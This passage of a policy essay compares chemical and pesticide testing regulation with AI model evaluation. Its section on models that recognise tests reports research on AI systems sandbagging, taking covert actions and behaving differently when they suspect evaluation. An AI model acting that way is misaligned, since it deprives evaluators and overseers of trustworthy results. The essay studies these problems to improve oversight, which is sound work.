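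GLP doesn't cover articles about laboratory studies either. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup posed no health risk to people. In 2017 a lawsuit made public an internal Monsanto email that discussed saving money on a new paper by having staff write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The email said the company had handled the 2000 review this way. Scientists went on citing the review, and Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) counts 614 citations in one database.

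The journal retracted the review in late 2025, after the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked it to. Retraction Watch says the notice appeared online in November, and critics of the retraction date it to the 29th. Mealey's *Journal Editor Retracts Article On Safety Of Roundup Due To 'Critical Issues'* (2025) gives 5 December. The editor retracted the article mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently helped write it without being named as authors. He also objected that its conclusion about cancer relied on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed. Nestle (2026) quotes another reason, that Monsanto may have paid the authors without the article disclosing it.

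Bayer, which bought Monsanto, replied that the acknowledgments had thanked the company's scientists for their contributions. Sixty-six scientists, several of them from chemical companies or consultancies, want the retraction reversed. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues object that the editor identified no scientific error, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviewers who could see them reached similar conclusions. Helmut Greim, the lead author of one of those later reviews, also signed the objection.

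They are right that the retraction is weak evidence about whether glyphosate causes cancer, and the editor took no position on that question. But for 25 years many readers thought the review was independent. EPA was reassessing glyphosate when the article was retracted, and a spokesman said the new assessment would not rely on it, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

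### Protocols and records for AI tests

AI developers have the same conflict of interest as pesticide companies, and far fewer rules about how to run a test. Microsoft concluded from its eight case studies of other fields that AI testing needs rigour, standardization and interpretability. Rigour means defining what a test measures and why it matters, standardization means agreeing how to run it, and interpretability means knowing what a result implies for a decision. GLP and the OECD guidelines mostly provide standardization. EPA's levels of concern help with interpretability, since anyone can look up what a quotient of 0.6 means for fish. The German stream dispute was largely about rigour, and decades of standard testing hadn't settled it.

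A fixed protocol is harder to write for an AI model than for a rat study because evaluators often have to experiment with prompts and tools first. Fixing every prompt beforehand would lock in weak elicitation. The AI Security Institute partly addresses this by using one set of tasks to work out how to get the best performance from a model and a separate set to measure it. A developer could experiment on the first set, then write down the tasks, the passing score, the number of attempts and the amount of effort before the real test.

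It matters that developers fix the setup and the alarm threshold before running a test. If a model's score is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, depending on details of the setup, a developer that runs the test once has a 50% chance of a reassuring result. If it tries five setups with independent results and reports only the lowest score, the chance is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). Developers publish thresholds for some tests, but readers mostly have to trust that they set those thresholds before seeing the scores.

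Test records should be easy to keep for AI models, because a computer can save everything a model wrote and did, whereas a pathologist's slides from a chemical test fade and take up storage space. The evaluators also need to save the exact version of the model, the software around it and the grader's instructions, or nobody can repeat the test.

A developer can save every transcript without showing them to anyone else. Under the EU Code of Practice, developers should give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but they would probably miss a rare problem. If something went wrong in 1% of the transcripts, for instance because the model's software tools crashed, five samples would include a bad one only 5% of the time. It would take about 300 to have a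 95% chance of finding one. A GLP inspector can go through all the raw data of a study, and an AI inspector could have software search every transcript for crashes, refusals and signs of cheating.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outside AI evaluators usually get a connection to the developer's computers for a few days, whereas a contract laboratory testing a weedkiller gets a supply of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators tend to have limited time, limited information that they often can't verify, and no view of the model's internal workings. Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The institute's early plan allowed one to two weeks for its lightest set of automated tests, including checking and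 reporting, and several weeks for its deepest.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that a report can at least state what the evaluators had to work with.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to it and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
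| AL3 | Full access to its internal workings, and permission to train it further | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what this means in practice. The three access levels are meant to match the different standards it mentions. Even at AL1, evaluators can tell a refusal from a real lack of ability if the developer supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests and lets them read its reasoning. At AL3, they can also check whether a little extra training brings out abilities that the ordinary tests missed.

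Giving evaluators more access creates risks for the developer. They could work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities, misuse the version without refusals, or take what they learn to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that are routine elsewhere, such as accounts that expire automatically and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. That seems reasonable for AL2, but AL3 for a model that can break into a current browser would need much tighter security, and perhaps an evaluator who works inside the developer's building.

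### Who checks the evaluators?

Under the OECD system, a national authority inspects testing laboratories and can declare a study non-compliant, as India's authority did with Palamur's study. AI evaluators also have some standards. One of them, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including that evaluators have enough technical access to assess what they claim to assess. But no government seems to run an inspection programme for AI evaluators.

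*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI companies, or evaluators under contract to them, are largely responsible for verifying safety. It favors the approach in aviation, where software makers must keep records detailed enough for a public authority to audit. IBT was also an outside laboratory under contract. An evaluator that depends on a developer for both its fee and its access to the next model is in much the same position, even if everyone involved is honest. A regulator could reduce the pressure this dependence creates by assigning evaluators itself and billing the developer.

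Countries have barely begun to recognize each other's AI test results. The British institute has done joint testing with the Americans, and it has published Inspect, its evaluation software, so that others can run the same tests in the same way. No agreement comparable to the 1981 OECD decision seems to oblige one government to accept another's AI results.

Duplicate testing by different countries hardly matters for automated tests, because repeating one costs far less than repeating a 90-day rat study. It would matter for laboratory trials with human volunteers. If one trial cost $6 million and five countries each required their own, developers would pay $30 million to learn roughly the same thing. Secrecy is a bigger problem than cost. The US government classifies its hacking tests, and another country can't easily rely on a result without knowing what the test was.

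### Models that recognise a test

A weedkiller has the same effect on a rat whether or not anyone is recording the result. Chemical regulators can therefore concentrate on whether the people running the tests are honest and careful. AI evaluators also have to ask whether the model behaves the same way outside the test.

The nearest precedent comes from EPA's regulation of vehicle emissions. In 2015 the agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a lot of text about AI evaluations and because many tests look artificial.

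Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given one random test and one random real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. These results come from asking models directly, so they don't measure whether models notice tests unprompted or act differently when they do.

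Two results from 2025 suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its behaviour. In an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked in about 13% of transcripts that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested. When the researchers edited its reasoning to remove that idea, covert actions became more common, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

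A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Apollo gave several models an arithmetic test, along with documents stating that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the questions right when a high score had no such consequence and 34% when it did. The documents gave the model an explicit reason to fail, so the experiment shows that a model can sandbag but provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary evaluations.

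Sandbagging is difficult to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team at the British institute and its partners trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models and couldn't do so reliably. Some of the models imitated a weaker model so well that no one could identify them from their answers alone. Further training worked better, and a single correct example could be enough to bring back a hidden skill. But the training also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

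These models are all at least a year old, and their successors are much more capable, so the figures are more likely to understate the problem than overstate it.

Evaluators have several partial remedies. They can make tests look more like real work, for example by building them from actual conversations. They can also read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. Evaluators with AL3 access, but not outside evaluators with only AL1 access, can suppress the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did, or train the model further and see whether its score rises sharply.

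Running more tests helps less with AI models than with chemicals, because a model may recognise tests and hide a dangerous ability. If a test misses the ability 20% of the time by chance, three independent tests will all miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if the misses happen because one model in five hides the ability whenever it recognises a test, all three tests will miss it in the same models, and the combined miss rate will stay at 20%.

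Researchers measured exhaust on the road and caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests. Developers can likewise compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use. This works for common faults, such as taking actions nobody asked for. But a model's hidden ability to help with a weapon might not show up in usage records until somebody had already asked for that help.

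## Decisions made while data are missing

For most chemicals, regulators usually have no study to read, so good laboratory practice cannot help them. In the early 1980s, a committee of the National Research Council tried to measure this gap for the US government's National Toxicology Program. It drew 675 substances at random from a list of about 66,000. According to National Academies Press' *Sample of 675 Substances and Subsample of 100 Substances*, these fell into seven categories: pesticide ingredients, cosmetics, drugs, food additives and three groups of industrial chemicals, divided by how much companies made. The committee looked for toxicity data on all 675, then had experts examine 100 of them in detail.

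The National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing* (1984) estimated that a complete assessment of health hazards was possible for about 10% of pesticide ingredients and for none of the industrial chemicals. About 64% of pesticide ingredients lacked even minimal data, as did 78% of the industrial chemicals made in the largest amounts. The pesticide figure includes solvents and other "inert" ingredients, which had been tested much less than the active ingredients.

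The data gap for industrial chemicals is still wide, partly because the 1976 TSCA made it hard for EPA to require tests. About 42,000 chemicals are in active commercial use in the United States. EPA's *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), a draft for outside review, estimates that 15% of these chemicals have traditional repeated-dose animal studies and 1% have studies of harm to the nervous system.

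REACH was supposed to fix this in Europe, but many of the dossiers companies file have gaps. In 2016 ECHA ran 183 compliance checks on selected dossiers and asked for more data in 168 cases, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that 214 checks led to 208 requests in 2025.

ECHA tends to check dossiers it already suspects, so these figures exaggerate how common the gaps are. A study by two German government agencies is a better guide because it covered high-volume chemicals in general. It found that only 31% had compliant registrations, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Companies usually respond when ECHA objects, and it judged 70% of the 241 replies it assessed in 2025 sufficient. Meanwhile, the company can normally keep selling the substance, so in practice "no data, no market" often lets companies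 sell with some of the data and supply the rest only if asked.

### Selling a pesticide before the studies are finished

US pesticide law explicitly allows a company to sell a pesticide before finishing some of the required studies. EPA can grant a conditional registration for a new active ingredient if the company hasn't had enough time to produce a required study. EPA must also find that using the product in the meantime won't cause unreasonable harm and is in the public interest. The registration lists the studies the company must still submit. Companies can also get conditional registrations for new uses of an existing pesticide and for near-copies of products already on sale. Both usually involve less uncertainty than a new active ingredient.

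Bayer wanted to sell the insecticide clothianidin as a coating for corn and canola seed. The growing plant takes up the insecticide, so some of it ends up in pollen and nectar, and EPA's scientists wanted a field study of the long-term effects on honey bee colonies. In 2003 EPA registered clothianidin without the field study, on condition that Bayer deliver the study by December 2004.

EPA later moved the deadline to May 2005 and let Bayer do the study on canola in Canada. Bayer delivered it more than a year after the new deadline. EPA's reviewers called it scientifically sound in November 2007, and in April 2010 the agency made the registration unconditional. Seven months later, EPA scientists who were considering clothianidin for cotton and mustard reexamined the study, found deficiencies, and wrote that another field study was needed.

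The researchers had put the hives in fields of about one hectare, an obvious weakness because the bees may have collected much of their food elsewhere. None of this proves that clothianidin was destroying colonies, but farmers had been planting treated seed for seven years and EPA still lacked a good answer to the question it had asked in 2003. The EU banned outdoor use of clothianidin in 2018 because of the risk to bees.

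A conditional registration also weakens the company's incentive to finish studies quickly. Before approval, a late study delays sales. Once the product is approved, a late study has no consequences for the company unless EPA enforces the deadline, while an unfavourable result could end sales.

EPA can't enforce a deadline unless it knows the deadline has passed. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA couldn't say how many conditional registrations it had granted. Officials couldn't change a product's status in the database once the company had met all the conditions, and staff had labelled some registrations as conditional that weren't. According to EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014), GAO wanted EPA to make its staff consistently track the studies companies owed until it had an automated system. GAO had first pointed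 out the record-keeping problem in 1986.

EPA replied that its own 2012 review had found no effect on the safety of its approved products, according to *Environmental advocates target possible flaws in EPA pesticide system* (2013). The next year it published a table of every active ingredient that had started out with a conditional registration since the 2000 fiscal year. AgroPages' *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page* (2014) reports that the "vast majority" of companies had delivered their data and EPA had finished reviewing it. This is a fairly good answer to the charge that companies ignored their obligations, but a weaker answer to the charge of poor oversight. Clothianidin, for example, would count as a success in such a table because Bayer submitted the study and EPA reviewed it.

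NRDC, an environmental group that had used clothianidin as one of its main examples, notes in *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess* that GAO identified two more pesticides with poor follow-through, foramsulfuron and acetamiprid.

### Thirty years of screening for hormone effects

EPA had a study of clothianidin, although it was disputed. By contrast, the agency has spent most of three decades getting tests started in its programme to find chemicals that interfere with hormones.

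In August 1996 Congress told EPA to screen all pesticides for oestrogen-like effects and to start within three years. EPA set up the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program in 1998, and chose to cover male hormones, the thyroid and wildlife as well. The programme has two tiers. Tier 1 consists of 11 tests, five on cells or tissues and six on live animals, which show whether a chemical might interact with a hormone system. Tier 2 tests show whether the interaction causes harm, and at what dose.

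The law required validated tests, so EPA had to show that each one gave reliable results in different laboratories. According to EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024), the agency created a committee to advise on validation in 2001 and replaced it with another in 2004. Outside scientists reviewed the proposed Tier 1 tests in 2008. EPA began sending companies test orders for the first 67 chemicals in October 2009, 13 years after Congress had acted.

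Companies dropped 15 of the 67 chemicals, and EPA published results for the other 52 in June 2015. According to EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) Tier 1 Assessments*, 20 showed no sign of interacting with hormones. Another 14 did, but EPA already had enough information to conclude that they posed no risk. It recommended Tier 2 tests for the remaining 18, some of which needed more than one. Thirteen needed a reproduction study in medaka (a small fish), five a study of developing amphibians, and four a study of thyroid effects in mammals. EPA finished the guidelines for the fish and amphibian tests that August, two months after recommending the tests.

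Few of those 18 chemicals seem to have got much further. EPA's results page, last updated in July 2026, still describes Tier 2 as testing that the agency "plans to require" and doesn't give the number of tests completed. The manufacturer of at least one, the weedkiller DCPA, completed the thyroid study. EPA received it in 2022, and the findings were serious enough that EPA suspended the product in an emergency order in 2024. EPA also chose 109 more chemicals for Tier 1 in 2013, but its timeline, which runs to late 2023, lists no test orders for them.

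Scientific difficulties were only part of the reason for the programme's delays. EPA's inspector general criticised its slow progress in 2011 and again in 2021. EPA (2025) blamed a lack of fast, cheap methods, weak support from the agency's leaders under the previous administration, and repeated presidential budget proposals to eliminate the programme's funding. Former EPA staff, in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Proposed Partial Settlement Agreement and Consent Decree* (2024), add that keeping the programme separate from ordinary pesticide registration contributed to the delay.

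*Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023), EPA's plan in the Federal Register to restart the program, largely abandons that separation. For many newer pesticides, companies had already submitted an updated study of reproduction in rats with their ordinary applications. Tier 2 would have required the same study for oestrogen and male hormones in people, so EPA could skip Tier 1 for those products. EPA had been collecting some of the data Congress wanted for years without saying that they met that need.

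Most of the missing data concerned older pesticides. Of the 403 pesticide cases that still needed a decision, 317 lacked both the updated study and an equivalent. EPA sorted these 317 into priority groups with the help of computer models that combine the results of many quick cell tests. The models indicated possible hormone activity in 30 cases (Group 1) and none in 161 (Group 3). EPA had no model results for the other 126 (Group 2).

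By then farmworker and environmental groups had sued. In the autumn of 2024 EPA sent data call-ins, its orders for further studies, to companies that sell 24 of the Group 1 chemicals. It finalized a settlement of the lawsuit that December and announced it in January 2025. Progress on the other groups has been slow. EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* lists more than 200 chemicals as of 31 March 2026 and records one data call-in, for the fungicide tolclofos-methyl. For most of the others, including clothianidin, the status column is blank. EPA plans to deal with most of these chemicals during their regular reviews, so a blank doesn't necessarily mean it has missed a deadline. But 30 years after Congress asked for the screening, EPA has not yet recorded whether it needs more data on the chemicals with blank entries.

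### When a quick test is worth more than a good one

People went on using these pesticides while EPA validated its tests. A cruder test in 2000 might have been more useful than a better one in 2015. To compare options like these, economists calculate the "value of information", which is how much a test is expected to improve a decision. A test that can't change the decision has no value in this sense, however accurate it is. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, added a term for the harm that happens while everyone waits:

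net benefit = value of the result if it arrived today − cost of delay − cost of the test

EPA used this formula to compare a new test with the traditional two-year rat study. In the new test, laboratory staff give rats a chemical for five days, then measure gene activity in 12 tissues to find the lowest dose that disturbs it in a consistent way. The test shows roughly what dose people should stay below, but not what disease the chemical might cause.

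The five-day test is only slightly less precise than the two-year study. For an untested chemical, EPA put the typical error in its toxicity estimate at a factor of about 8. The five-day test cuts this to about 2.5, and the two-year study to about 2.1. The two results are close because much of the remaining uncertainty is about how people differ from rats, which affects both tests.

In one of EPA's central scenarios, the whole US population has a moderate exposure to an untested chemical, and each case of illness costs $10,000 a year. Over 20 years, the results are:

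| | Five-day test | Two-year study |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the assessment is finished | 6 months | 8 years |
| Cost of the test | $200,000 | $4 million |
| Value of the result if it arrived today | $133 billion | $143 billion |
| Cost of delay | $12 billion | $169 billion |
| Net benefit | $121 billion | −$26 billion |

The two-year study gives a better answer, but people are exposed for so long while waiting for it that society would be better off without the study. The cost of the tests hardly matters. EPA (2023) ran 153 scenarios for a regulator who weighs health benefits against the cost of controls, and the quick test did better than the slow one in all of them. But in 29 scenarios, even the quick test had a negative net benefit. These included cases where exposure was so high that the regulator would do better to restrict the chemical immediately, on existing evidence, than to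 wait six months.

The result changes if the regulator cannot act without strong evidence, which was close to EPA's position under the 1976 TSCA. In the same central scenario, the two-year study is then worth $135 billion, because the regulator would never act without a test. The five-day test is still worth about twice as much.

EPA developed the quick test it was assessing, and some of its assumptions favour that test. It estimated the test's precision from only 14 chemicals. Four of the slow option's eight years are for writing and reviewing the assessment after the rat study is finished, so speeding up that work would remove much of the disadvantage. EPA also assumed that the regulator does nothing while it waits. The general conclusion still seems sound for a chemical that many people are already exposed to, and the final version of the study, by Devito, Harrill and colleagues (2024),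 reached it too.

### Short tests before AI releases

AI developers have moved towards quick tests as well. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving its staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

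Any support that EPA's calculation gives to short tests depends on its assumption that people are already exposed. The public isn't exposed to an unreleased model while its developer tests it, so the main drawback of delay is that people wait longer for the benefits. The delay may be well worth it if the possible harm is large.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would bring society $10 million of benefits a week, but there is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous ability that would cause $2 billion of damage. The expected damage from releasing it untested is then $200 million. A one-week test would catch the ability 60% of the time, and an eight-week test 90% of the time. If either test catches it, the developer can add safeguards that prevent the damage. The one-week test prevents $120 million of expected damage and costs $10 million in delay, for a net benefit of $110 million.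 The eight-week test prevents $180 million and costs $80 million, for a net benefit of $100 million, so the shorter test is slightly better.

If the possible damage is $20 billion, the long test has the higher net benefit, at $1.72 billion against $1.19 billion. The two options have equal net benefits when the possible damage is about $2.3 billion. A developer that expects a rival to release a similar model next week would use a lower figure for the damage, since holding back its own model would prevent less of it. If every developer reasons this way, none of them runs the long test.

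Limiting the release can be better than either option. If vetted customers could get half the benefits during the eight weeks without causing any of the damage, the delay would cost only $40 million. The long test would then be worth $140 million even in the $2 billion case.

### Studies still owed and dangers not ruled out

A developer that hasn't finished testing a model can release it with ordinary safeguards and run the remaining tests afterwards. As with conditional registration, customers get the product before the evidence is complete, and the developer is betting that the remaining results will be reassuring.

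The developer can instead assume that the model is dangerous and apply the safeguards a dangerous model would need. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI did it when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. People sometimes describe both approaches as releasing a model "under uncertainty", but adding safeguards is much closer to the 2016 version of TSCA, which makes EPA restrict a new chemical when data are missing. It also resembles the scenarios in which EPA's calculation favoured restricting a chemical without waiting for a test.

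The difference matters most if the missing study is never finished. A model released with ordinary safeguards keeps them, so the developer has little reason to finish a study that might show they are too weak, as with Bayer's bee study. If the developer has assumed the worst, the strict safeguards stay. Because they cost money and annoy customers, the developer has a reason to finish the study and find out whether it can relax them.

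The same release can involve both approaches. OpenAI applied strict cyber safeguards to Astra, but the British institute had not completed its slower tests of how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. For those tests, the release was something like a conditional registration, except that no law sets a date for them or makes OpenAI's right to sell Astra depend on them. EPA, by contrast, told Bayer which study it owed and when, and could have cancelled the registration if the study hadn't arrived.

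A deadline like Bayer's would be too slow for AI. EPA accepted the bee study four years after it approved clothianidin, and by then a frontier model would probably be several generations out of date. It would make more sense to require the missing results before the developer releases its next major model. The developer would then have a strong reason to deliver them on time, much as a pesticide company does before its first sale.

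## Products that were already on the market

A law that requires tests before sale doesn't cover products already on the market. When Congress passed TSCA in 1976, American companies were selling tens of thousands of industrial chemicals that no agency had reviewed. Lawmakers can let such products stay on sale untested, which is known as grandfathering, or make companies supply the missing evidence by some date. TSCA grandfathered existing chemicals, while FIFRA and REACH required the evidence, though in different ways.

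### The chemicals TSCA left in use

About 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979. EPA listed them in an inventory, and companies could keep making them without testing them. By 1994 EPA had reviewed the risks of about 2% of them, according to GAO. In *Chemical Regulation*, GAO's testimony to the Senate, Stephenson (2006) counted only five existing chemicals or chemical groups that EPA had banned or limited in 30 years. One of the five was PCBs, which Congress had singled out in the Act.

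Over the same period, EPA's reviews led to some action on more than 3,600 new chemicals. EPA needed much less proof to restrict a new chemical than one already on the market, so this doesn't necessarily mean the new chemicals were more dangerous.

In 1998 EPA tried to get round the problem by inviting companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts above a million pounds (450 tonnes) a year. Eight years later, more than 200 of these chemicals still had no company that had agreed to provide data. EPA also had no way to add a chemical to the programme if its production later rose above a million pounds. In 2012 the agency chose 83 existing chemicals for risk assessment. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* estimated the next year that assessing them would take EPA at least a decade at its pace at the time.

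### Forty-five years of asbestos rules

Asbestos should have been the easiest chemical already on the market to ban. By the 1960s, scientists widely agreed that this fire-resistant mineral fibre causes lung disease and cancer, including mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) reports that EPA therefore made asbestos the test case for its power over existing chemicals.

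EPA issued a staged ban on almost all asbestos products in 1989, ten years after it started work. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less, and cost $450 million to $800 million. That comes to roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) found that EPA had not supported the ban with substantial evidence. For some products, most of the estimated benefit came from data on "analogous" exposures, and EPA had revealed this method only after the public hearings closed. EPA had also left many health benefits out of its figures. It had compared a ban with doing nothing, but not with milder measures such as warning labels.

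The Fifth Circuit left one part of EPA's asbestos ban in place. In November 1991, it clarified its decision in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency*, limiting that part to products that nobody was making, importing or processing when EPA issued the rule. EPA could therefore keep abandoned asbestos products from coming back, but companies could go on selling the current ones.

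EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under TSCA until after Congress amended the law in 2016. Many people at EPA and in environmental groups blamed the original law for making the agency weigh a ban's costs against its benefits. Rothschild, who studied EPA's archives, disagrees. She blames EPA's refusal to put numbers on all the benefits, and a long dispute with the White House budget office over whether EPA or the workplace safety agency should deal with asbestos. In her view, EPA had enough information to show that the asbestos ban was worth its cost. Even if she is right, EPA had to build the whole case itself, and companies kept selling asbestos during the ten years this took.

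In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The banned uses include brake parts, gaskets and the diaphragms some factories use to make chlorine. The phase-outs last from months to years. EPA later planned to rewrite the rule but dropped the plan in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

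On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the new asbestos ban. Industry groups had argued that the ban was too strict, and a union and several health groups had argued that it was too weak. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, held that none of them had properly shown a direct enough stake in the rule to sue, so the court did not decide whether the rule was lawful. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive a challenge on appeal. EPA's wider power over chemicals already on the market is still in doubt. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*, reports that two months before the asbestos ruling, other judges on the same court struck down EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride.

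The 2024 ban also came too late for most victims. Rothschild cites an estimate that asbestos kills more than 40,000 Americans a year, and the diseases it causes usually take decades to develop. The ban doesn't cover asbestos already in buildings.

### Re-registering old pesticides

Congress wanted old pesticides to meet the same standards as new ones, so in 1972 it told EPA to re-register between 30,000 and 60,000 existing products by 1976. Ferguson and Gray (1989) explain in *1988 FIFRA Amendments* that this was hopeless because EPA had no usable catalogue of the studies in its own files and no good way to make companies supply the missing ones. EPA planned to rely on the studies it had, but stopped work after learning of the fraud at Industrial Bio-Test in 1976.

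In 1978 Congress removed the deadline and gave EPA the power to order new data. By the 1980s the agency was completing a first review of about 25 active ingredients a year and didn't have the money to go faster.

In 1988 Congress set a nine-year timetable in five phases and made the companies help pay for it:

1. EPA listed the active ingredients in order of priority.
2. Companies said whether they wanted to keep each ingredient. If they did, they identified the missing studies, promised to supply them, and paid the first part of a fee of up to $150,000.
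3. Companies summarized their existing studies and paid the rest.
4. EPA checked whether they had found all the gaps, and ordered any other studies it needed.
5. EPA reviewed the results and decided whether the ingredient could stay on sale.

Hornstein reports in *Regulating Pesticides* that by 1993 EPA was admitting it might miss its 1997 deadline and not finish until 2002, 2004 or later. He noted that companies had little to fear from sending data late, because EPA could suspend a product's registration but had to restore it, with no further penalty, once the company delivered the study. He wanted Congress to set a date for automatically suspending high-priority pesticides that still had serious data gaps.

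EPA made its last decisions on active ingredients in September 2008, 32 years after the original deadline. EPA's *Reregistration and Other Review Programs Predating Pesticide Registration Review* reports that the programme covered 613 groups of related ingredients. EPA completed its review of 384 groups, and the other 229 (37%) lost all their registrations before it reached a decision. EPA (2007) classes these as voluntary cancellations, and EPA's *Pesticide Reregistration Facts* places most or all of them early in the programme.

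The requirement to promise studies and pay a fee therefore probably removed many old pesticides long before EPA could have reviewed them. But a company deciding whether to pay for studies considers profit as well as safety, so it might drop a harmless weedkiller that sold badly and pay to keep a more dangerous one that sold well. Ferguson and Gray expected some useful products to disappear for this reason.

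The individual products took even longer than the ingredients. In 2016, 4,621 of the 24,975 products were still waiting for a decision, and EPA aimed to finish the last conventional ones in 2026. By 2016 it had also started its regular 15-year reviews.

### REACH's deadlines

The EU set its deadlines for registering existing substances by tonnage. Companies had to register those above 1,000 tonnes a year by 2010, those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes by 2013, and those between 1 and 100 tonnes by 31 May 2018, according to ChemistryViews' *21,551 Chemicals Registered on EU Market*. They had to register known carcinogens by 2010 even at one tonne a year. A company that missed its deadline could no longer legally sell the substance.

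By the last deadline, companies had filed 88,319 registrations for 21,551 substances (Braunschweiler, *Registration post 2018*, 2018). The EU's chemicals agency had expected about 30,000 substances (ICIS, *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone*, 2018). Companies may have stopped selling some of the missing substances or cut production below one tonne, or the forecast may have been too high. The last deadline brought in 7,462 substances that nobody had registered before (ECHA, *REACH 2018 registration statistics*, 2018).

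This is a far better record than TSCA's, at least in the number of substances with some data. But the German study of high-volume chemicals showed that many of the dossiers were poor. ECHA can't correct this quickly. Its compliance checks covered 196 substances in 2025, according to Product Safety Letter, and at that rate checking all 21,551 would take 110 years. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (June 2026) reported that ECHA still considered poor data and late updates problems.

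Britain has since gone back to grandfathering. After leaving the EU, it created its own version of REACH, let companies carry over their EU registrations, and gave them several more years to submit the data. Most of the dossiers it had received by the end of 2025 therefore contained little data, according to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* by HSE, the British regulator. HSE checked new substances instead and completed 13 checks in 2025.

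### Do tests for new products protect old ones?

Testing only new products can keep worse ones on sale. Suppose an old degreaser makes 40 workers ill every year, and a new one would make only 10 ill. The new degreaser would earn its manufacturer $2 million before the cost of testing, but the tests cost $3 million. The company drops it, and the old one continues to make 30 more workers ill each year than the new one would have. If the old degreaser needed the same tests, its makers would have to raise the price or withdraw it, and the new one would have a better chance of replacing it.

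There is some evidence that this happens. Stephenson reported that companies often gave up on a new chemical when EPA asked for tests and they were unsure of its market. Before REACH, Europe required tests on new substances starting at just 10 kilograms a year, but not on most of the roughly 100,000 already on the market in 1981. By 2001 the European Commission had counted only about 2,700 new substances, or 135 a year. The United States, which required a notice but no tests, averaged more than 700 a year. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough, partly because the American total includes many polymers that Europe left out.

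Hornstein saw the same bias in pesticide law, where old products stayed on sale despite doubts that would have kept a new one off the market. Congress had reduced the bias in 1978 by allowing conditional registration of new products similar to old ones. The new products could then be sold despite gaps in their data, as the old ones were, which made competition fairer.

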